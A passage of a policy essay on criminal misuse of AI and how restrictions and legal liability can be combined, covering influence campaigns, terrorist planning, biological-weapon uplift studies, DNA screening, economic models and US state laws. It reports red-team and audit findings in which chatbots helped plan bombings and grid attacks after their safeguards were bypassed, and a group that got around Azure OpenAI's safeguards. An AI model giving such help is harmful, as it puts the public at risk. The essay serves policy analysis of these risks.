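Account bans have interrupted some attacks, and early access to strong models has helped defenders find flaws before attackers. Neither measure relies on a filter to detect a person's intentions from a single request.

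### Political influence campaigns

Influence campaigns often deceive people more about who is speaking or how many people agree than about any particular fact. A fake account and a sincere voter may post the same words, so a filter that blocked political arguments would silence many honest people and miss much of the deception.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important terrorist uses of AI, because groups can now produce tailored text, pictures, video and translations at little cost. It predicts that AI's overall effect on terrorism will be gradual rather than revolutionary.

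It is less certain that cheaper propaganda changes many minds. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that conversations with AI models shifted people's political views in experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. But the participants had agreed to talk to a model, while a propagandist first has to get strangers to pay attention.

The case of Steve Kramer, a political consultant, shows what punishment can do. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Investigators soon identified Kramer, who admitted commissioning the calls. A federal regulator fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. The phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

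Kramer lived within reach of American courts, unlike the staff of a foreign intelligence agency. Platforms can counter foreign campaigns by removing networks of fake accounts, and developers can close the accounts used to produce the material, as Anthropic reports doing. A restriction on cloning candidates' voices would also do little damage to honest political speech.

### Planning of violence by individuals

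In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a Dutch think tank, reported finding at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Its paper *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* also describes the August arrest of a Montreal teenager whom police suspected of planning a school attack with AI. A plotter's use of a chatbot doesn't show that he needed it.

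Organised groups use AI too. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told Juelich they had begun using it years ago (*Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). ICCT describes research based on interviews with the group's militants, who had used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful.

The safeguards against this kind of misuse are weak. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the US Congress's auditors released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Two helped plan vehicle bombings and the other two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid. Each chatbot's safeguards activated at some point, but the auditors got past them with common techniques. After checking the plans with experts, the auditors judged them feasible.

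Other tests found large differences between models:

- In late 2025, researchers posed as users planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time on average. Perplexity helped every time, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases.
- Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies, tested 27 models. According to ICCT, a third of them gave answers that the testers considered helpful to terrorists. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five failed the safety test.

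It is harder to say how much this help adds. CSIS points out that terrorist groups rarely innovate, because their existing methods work. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it into a plan in under 12 hours instead of weeks or months. The longer delay can matter, because in that time an angry person may calm down or mention the plan to someone who calls the police.

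Many attackers expect to die, so a longer sentence won't deter them. But they are often easy to trace, because they use ordinary accounts and write about their plans at length. The most useful measures are therefore monitoring, reports to the police when a threat is credible, and laws that allow an arrest for preparing an attack. Models can also refuse to explain how to build a bomb with little inconvenience to honest users.

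In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over accusations that ChatGPT had advised the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University (Bond, 2026, *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*). An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical and biological ones. A bombing can't kill as many people as a pandemic, but conventional attacks are far more common, and the GAO tests suggest that companies could improve.

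### Biological and chemical weapons

A contagious pathogen could kill millions of people, and no court could compensate for that. Chemical weapons usually kill only people near the release, although AI can help design them too. In 2021 two researchers changed a drug-discovery program, MegaSyn, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Anderljung and Hazell report that it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules within a few hours on a 2015 laptop. The program predicted that some would be deadlier than VX, a nerve agent. Someone would still have had to obtain the ingredients, make the molecules and test the predictions.

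Attackers differ in how they respond to threats. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that recommends cutting lone attackers off from information and materials. A government weapons programme can usually get both, so other countries have to deter it instead.

### How much do models help novices?

Early trials found little effect. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, an OpenAI study of 100 people found that GPT-4 gave people at most a mild benefit over using the internet alone, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between the attack plans people made with a model and those they made without one.

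Later models helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult biology problems and let some of them use AI. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

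In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

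Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did get further in most tasks, and 69% of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from those models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still plausible.

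The usual explanation was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another. They examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, which required participants to choose pieces of DNA and join them together:

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
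|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Many participants failed because they had the wrong plan, often after bad advice from a model. Of the 29 who had the right plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. But the participants who had the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work, so the success rate would probably be below 41% if everyone had the right plan.

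Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a larger benefit, with AI making novices five times as successful. This is only their judgement, but it suggests that they expect other obstacles to remain.

### Is information the main barrier?

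MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that quite a few scientists think existing controls are sufficient. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives them some support. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed. It later killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo with sarin, a chemical weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, treats skill, more than knowledge, as the main barrier for many untrained people.

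Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people can learn basic laboratory techniques in days or weeks and follow a complete procedure within months. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience, but they argue that the simplest routes to harm don't require that skill. They work for SecureBio, which campaigns for stronger biosecurity, but their point about basic skills is easy to check. American universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022.

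Information still matters when an attacker faces other barriers. Suppose he has a 20% chance of making a sound plan, a 10% chance of doing the laboratory work, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 50% chance of releasing the result successfully. His overall chance is 0.2%. If AI raises the first figure to 80% and the second to 15%, his overall chance rises sixfold to 1.2%, though the other barriers still make success unlikely.

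People with some university training may be a greater concern than novices. The review of the evidence suggests that they could gain more from AI, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents also let experts test many more designs than before.

Anthropic's September report gives five examples of worrying biological research by scientists. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* notes that work on a new vaccine can look much like work on a weapon, and that Anthropic chose to be cautious in all five cases. Some of these scientists may have had legitimate aims. Scientists with jobs and reputations are also easier to trace and deter than lone extremists, unless they work for their government.

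Developers have begun to measure, before releasing a new model, how much it would add to the help attackers can already get. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing open model, would. The trial covered only one virus, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, but it did compare the two models directly.

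### Slow defences and DNA orders

Defences against a new disease take months to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December, after nearly 1.5 million recorded deaths worldwide. Several governments now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If infections kept doubling every week, they would still increase about 20,000-fold in those 100 days.

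This makes it important to stop an attacker before he has a pathogen. Someone without a sample of a virus may need to order pieces of its DNA from a company. Many such companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work whichever AI model the attacker used, including an open model on his own computer. They also put little burden on honest people, because few of them need the genes of a deadly virus.

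Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, screening cut the attacker's chance of getting materials from 20% to 5%. His overall chance of success with AI would fall from 1.2% to 0.3%, close to his chance without AI.

But screening has gaps. Attackers can choose a company that doesn't screen, so checking every order at companies with 80% of the market won't necessarily stop 80% of attackers. Attackers might also divide an order among several companies, buy a machine that makes DNA, or take a pathogen from nature. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

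A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, argues that the five cases exposed gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research. She points out that Anthropic blocked the users voluntarily.

### How might a first attack happen?

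In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others published the Belfer Center paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. A pre-mortem is an exercise in imagining a failure and working backwards to its causes. The paper examines how a major cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen with AI's help, and looks for specific mistakes by developers, governments and the companies that distribute models. It presents two hypothetical scenarios.

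This approach treats an attack as the result of several people's decisions, not only the attacker's. A developer might release a model without adequate tests, a distributor might ignore warnings, and a government might leave DNA orders unchecked. Each could prevent some attacks without knowing who the attacker will be.

Scenarios can make an event seem more likely than it is because people can picture it. The study's nine closing predictions, which events could prove wrong, partly guard against this. But a first attack would test them only after people had been hurt, and one attack might not resemble the next.

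### The tests applied

The table summarises how each harm does on the six tests. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Harm | Worst case | Can anyone undo it? | Can punishment deter? | Can police trace offenders? | Does the request show misuse? | What AI adds | Most suitable measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | Life savings | Often | Seldom, if abroad | Seldom | Seldom | Lower cost, cloned voices | Refunds, account monitoring, consent checks for voices |
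| Harassment and defamation | A ruined reputation | Partly | Often | Often | Sometimes | Speed, realism | Punishment and lawsuits |
| Sexual deepfakes | Lasting distress | No | Often, if the victim knows the culprit | Often, if the victim knows the culprit | Usually | Realism without skill | Restrictions on tools, punishment for making or sharing |
| Cyberattack | Billions of dollars, sometimes lives | Partly | Some criminals, few state hackers | Seldom | Often not | Skill and speed | Vetted access, monitoring, faster repairs |
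| Political influence campaigns | A distorted election | Seldom | At home, not abroad | Sometimes | Seldom | Volume, tailored messages | Removal of fake accounts, limits on cloned voices |
| Violence by individuals | Dozens of deaths | No | Often not | Often | Sometimes | Faster planning | Refusals, reports to police, arrests for preparation |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Up to millions of deaths | No | Not the most determined | Uncertain | In some subjects | Uncertain but growing | Restrictions on models and materials |

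### When the tests conflict

Cyberattacks are the hardest case. The size of the harm and the difficulty of catching attackers favour strong restrictions, but defenders ask models for the same help as attackers do. Broad filters have already blocked many security workers. A developer can reduce this conflict by sorting requests into finer categories, as Anthropic does for hacking.

Biology has a similar conflict, but far fewer people need the most dangerous knowledge, and most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them. If vetting cost $200 per person, a developer would spend $1 million to vet 5,000 virologists and $1 billion to vet five million security workers. Strong restrictions with exceptions for vetted users are therefore more practical in biology than in cybersecurity.

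In cases of individual violence, an attacker may be easy to trace but impossible to deter. Tracing him is useful only if someone acts before the attack, which requires companies to monitor private conversations and police to question some people who would never have hurt anyone.

The size of a harm and how much AI adds to it can also favor different approaches. If an open model gives the same help with a pathogen, restricting a closed model may achieve little, even though the possible harm is enormous. Additional money is then better spent on DNA screening than on another filter, because an attacker who has downloaded a model still needs the materials.

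## Do the two work better together?

Most kinds of misuse call for both restrictions and the threat of punishment. Carmakers have faced a similar combination for decades, since they must meet safety standards and people can still sue them after a crash. Economists disagree about when the combination works better than either approach alone. Their models describe companies that cause accidents, but also apply to AI developers that could reduce misuse by spending more on safeguards.

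### What the economic models show

Shavell's 1984 model compares regulation with lawsuits. The regulator does not know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one rule for all of them. Some companies would escape lawsuits or could not pay the full damages.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the working paper behind that model, gives an example in which each company could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator relies on rules alone, the best rule makes every company spend $86.12 on precautions, which is right for the average company, too much for safer ones and too little for more dangerous ones. If victims can also sue, the chance of a suit is 90% and each company has $80,000 in assets, the best required spending falls to $70. This rule affects only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because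 the fear of a lawsuit makes the others spend more than $70 anyway.

If each company owns only $60,000 and the chance of a suit is 50%, lawsuits don't make any company do more than the rule requires. Liability therefore adds nothing, and the best rule is again $86.12. AI developers are probably closer to this case, since no court appears to have made one pay for a user's crime.

Even when using both works best, the gain can be tiny. In Shavell's figures for the richer companies, precautions and accidents together cost an average of $96.12 per company with the rule alone and about $94.77 with liability alone. Adding the $70 rule to liability saves less than a cent per company.

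A rule can also help when companies don't know what courts will demand. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, which became a journal article in 1990, studied this problem under negligence law. Suppose society would do best if a developer spent $4 million on safeguards. The developer thinks a court might demand nothing (a 50% chance), $4 million (25%) or $12 million (25%). The average demand is exactly right, but the developer still makes the wrong choice:

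| Spending on safeguards | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost, lawsuits alone | Developer's expected cost, lawsuits and a $1m minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10m | $5m | Not allowed |
| $1m | $8.5m | $5.25m | $9.5m |
| $4m | $5m | $5.25m | $6.5m |
| $12m | $4m | $12m | $12m |

With lawsuits alone, the developer spends nothing, because $4 million of safeguards would cut its expected damages by only $3.75 million. A legal minimum of $1 million rules out the most lenient outcome and leaves the other two equally likely, so spending $4 million becomes the developer's cheapest choice. The minimum works even though it is far below the ideal, and Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a rule combined with negligence law should generally be set that low.

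The result depends on whether courts accept the $1 million minimum as enough care. If they did, the developer would spend only that amount. A rule can also do harm when the law is already fairly clear. If the developer expects a court to demand either $3.8 million or $4.2 million, it will spend $4.2 million to be safe, which is slightly too much, and a stricter rule could only increase that spending.

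In *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Schmitz (2000) objects that the regulator in this model could require the ideal level and do without lawsuits. He also argues that Shavell's case for using both disappears if companies are equally rich and courts raise damages to make up for defendants who escape liability. In his own model, it makes sense to use both because some companies are richer than others.

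Suppose basic safeguards cost $100,000 and cut the chance of harm from 10% to 5%, and advanced ones cost another $400,000 and cut it to 2%. A start-up with $500,000 could cause $5 million of harm, but it cannot pay more than it has, so basic safeguards would reduce its expected damages by only $25,000, and it leaves them out. A rich company that could cause the same harm would save $250,000, so it installs them. Another rich company, which could cause $50 million of harm, also installs the advanced ones, because they save it a further $1.5 million. A rule requiring basic safeguards would make the start-up install them, while liability would still lead the company that could cause the most harm to install the advanced ones.

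### Making offenders easier to punish

Watermarks and logs can help police trace a cloned voice to an account while leaving people free to use the model. As Curl and Rozenshtein note, California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative models to make watermarking possible.

In the invented example of 40,000 frauds, only one led to a conviction. If watermarks raised the chance of linking a fraud to an AI account from 20% to 80%, and a duty to keep logs raised the chance of getting records from 50% to 90%, there would be about seven convictions. Identity checks that tripled the chance of tracing an account to a person would add two convictions on their own, but about 14 if the watermarks and logs were already in place. The measures work better together because each removes a different obstacle. Even with all three, about 22 convictions in 40,000 frauds would deter few people,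 and users of open models can often switch watermarking off.

### Penalties for breaking restrictions

The law can also punish people for defeating a restriction, whatever they do next. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works or selling tools for doing so. Someone who does this deliberately for profit faces up to five years in prison for a first offence.

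Microsoft relied partly on this law in a suit it filed in December 2024 against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to the company, the group used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service, got around the safeguards and sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. A court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group then began blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. They may never face an American court, but the suit disrupted their business.

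Better restrictions take more attempts to break, which makes penalties more effective. If a company has a 1% chance of noticing each attempt, it has a 63% chance of noticing at least one of 100. Repeated attempts to disguise a request are also better evidence of bad intent than the request itself.

Security researchers also try to jailbreak models. In 2001, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music watermarks after the recording industry threatened to sue him under copyright law. A ban on jailbreaking would need a clear exception for honest testing, since developers learn of many flaws from outsiders.

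### Learning which restrictions are missing

Lawsuits can reveal missing safeguards because courts can order companies to hand over internal records. They also pressure companies to act. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. The case involved harm to a user, not misuse, and OpenAI may already have been planning the controls.

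Incident reports can spread the same lessons without waiting for a trial, but a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to report as little as possible. American aviation deals with this problem by protecting pilots from some penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

### How one approach can weaken the other

A safety rule weakens liability if obeying it becomes a complete defence. American courts usually treat compliance only as evidence of care, but there are exceptions. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law suits over the safety of medical devices that federal regulators had approved after detailed review.

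The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill separate from the state's new AI law, proposed a similar defence for AI developers. It covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a report on its model, and had followed the protocol. The protocol must summarise the developer's tests and safeguards, but the bill sets no standard for how good they must be. Ball's safe harbour would at least require an outside body to check them.

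Liability can also lead companies to restrict too much. In 2018 the US Congress made it easier to prosecute and sue websites over prostitution and sex trafficking. Within days, Craigslist closed its entire personals section, although most people used it lawfully.

Finally, authorities who trust a safeguard can become less willing to believe victims. After British banks introduced payment cards with a chip and a PIN, they refused to refund some customers who reported fraud, arguing that the thief must have known the PIN. In 2010, researchers at Cambridge University showed that a thief could use a stolen card without knowing the PIN. Police could make the same mistake if they assumed that a well-protected chatbot could not have helped a suspect. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with AI.

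### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most advanced models. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
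|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

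New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California also reduced its maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

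The laws cover little of the misuse that people commonly experience. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This excludes voice-cloning fraud and a teenager's use of a nudify app. The definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, unless the same information is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. A cyberattack counts only if the AI acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so a criminal who closely directs an AI agent may fall outside the law. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

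Developers don't have to report most near misses either. If a jailbreak produced workable instructions for a weapon but nobody used them, the developer would normally have no duty to tell the state. Late in the process, California's legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cover only incidents that cause harm. The state will therefore miss many warnings that could show which restrictions need repair.

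Illinois's audits may reveal more. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state as the first to require them. Under the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and has proper internal controls. Passing that check doesn't establish that the company's safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

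None of the three laws requires a particular safeguard, such as a classifier, and none gives victims a new right to sue. The California law and the Illinois bill text expressly preserve existing legal duties and remedies, so a victim can still sue for negligence. The victim could use the developer's own framework as evidence, particularly if the developer had broken it. This gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write them vaguely.

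These laws look like the combination that both Shavell and Kolstad and his colleagues recommend, with a modest minimum standard and lawsuits to encourage companies to do more. In their models, a modest minimum makes sense only if the lawsuits are a real threat. As long as courts rarely hold developers responsible for users' crimes, the states have a good argument for stricter minimums. Gans's model also supports stricter minimums, since a rule that gave every provider effective guardrails would make liability redundant.

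In Schmitz's model, rules are most useful for companies too poor to fear a lawsuit, but the states put the heaviest duties on the richest companies. The states have a practical reason, since rich companies currently build most of the strongest models. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more laws.

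### Alcohol locks for convicted drivers

Ignition locks show how punishment and restriction can work together. A driver has to pass a breath test before the car will start, and the lock records each test. Many American states require the locks for people convicted of drunk driving, so other drivers are not restricted.

In a Maryland trial published in 1999, Kenneth Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 1,387 drivers with several alcohol offences to either an ignition-lock programme or the usual treatment. Within a year, 2.4% of drivers in the lock programme and 6.7% of the others had committed another alcohol-related traffic offence, a reduction of about 65%. In 2011, Randy Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies and found that repeat arrests typically fell by 67% while the locks were installed. After the locks came off, drivers generally reoffended about as often as those who had never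 had them.

The effect on the roads as a whole is smaller, as one would expect given that most drunk drivers in fatal crashes have no recent conviction and so would not have a lock. Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe compared 18 states that required locks for everyone convicted of drunk driving with 32 that did not, using data from 1999 to 2013. They estimated that the laws reduced deaths in alcohol-related crashes by 15%. Emma McGinty and colleagues studied 1982 to 2013 and found a 7% reduction in fatal crashes involving a driver over the legal limit. These estimates are less reliable than the Maryland trial because states that adopt such laws may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

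The locks also depend on the threat of punishment, because few people install one willingly. Robert Voas and colleagues reported in 2002 that fewer than 10% of eligible offenders typically installed one when they could give up driving instead. In one Indiana county, where a judge offered house arrest as the alternative, 62% installed the lock.

A court could restrict convicted AI offenders in a similar way. For instance, it could allow a man who had made sexual deepfakes to use only AI services that verify his identity and monitor his requests. He could get around the order by downloading an open model, much as a drunk driver can borrow a car without an ignition lock. Probation officers would therefore have to inspect his devices, as they already do for some people convicted of sexual offences online.
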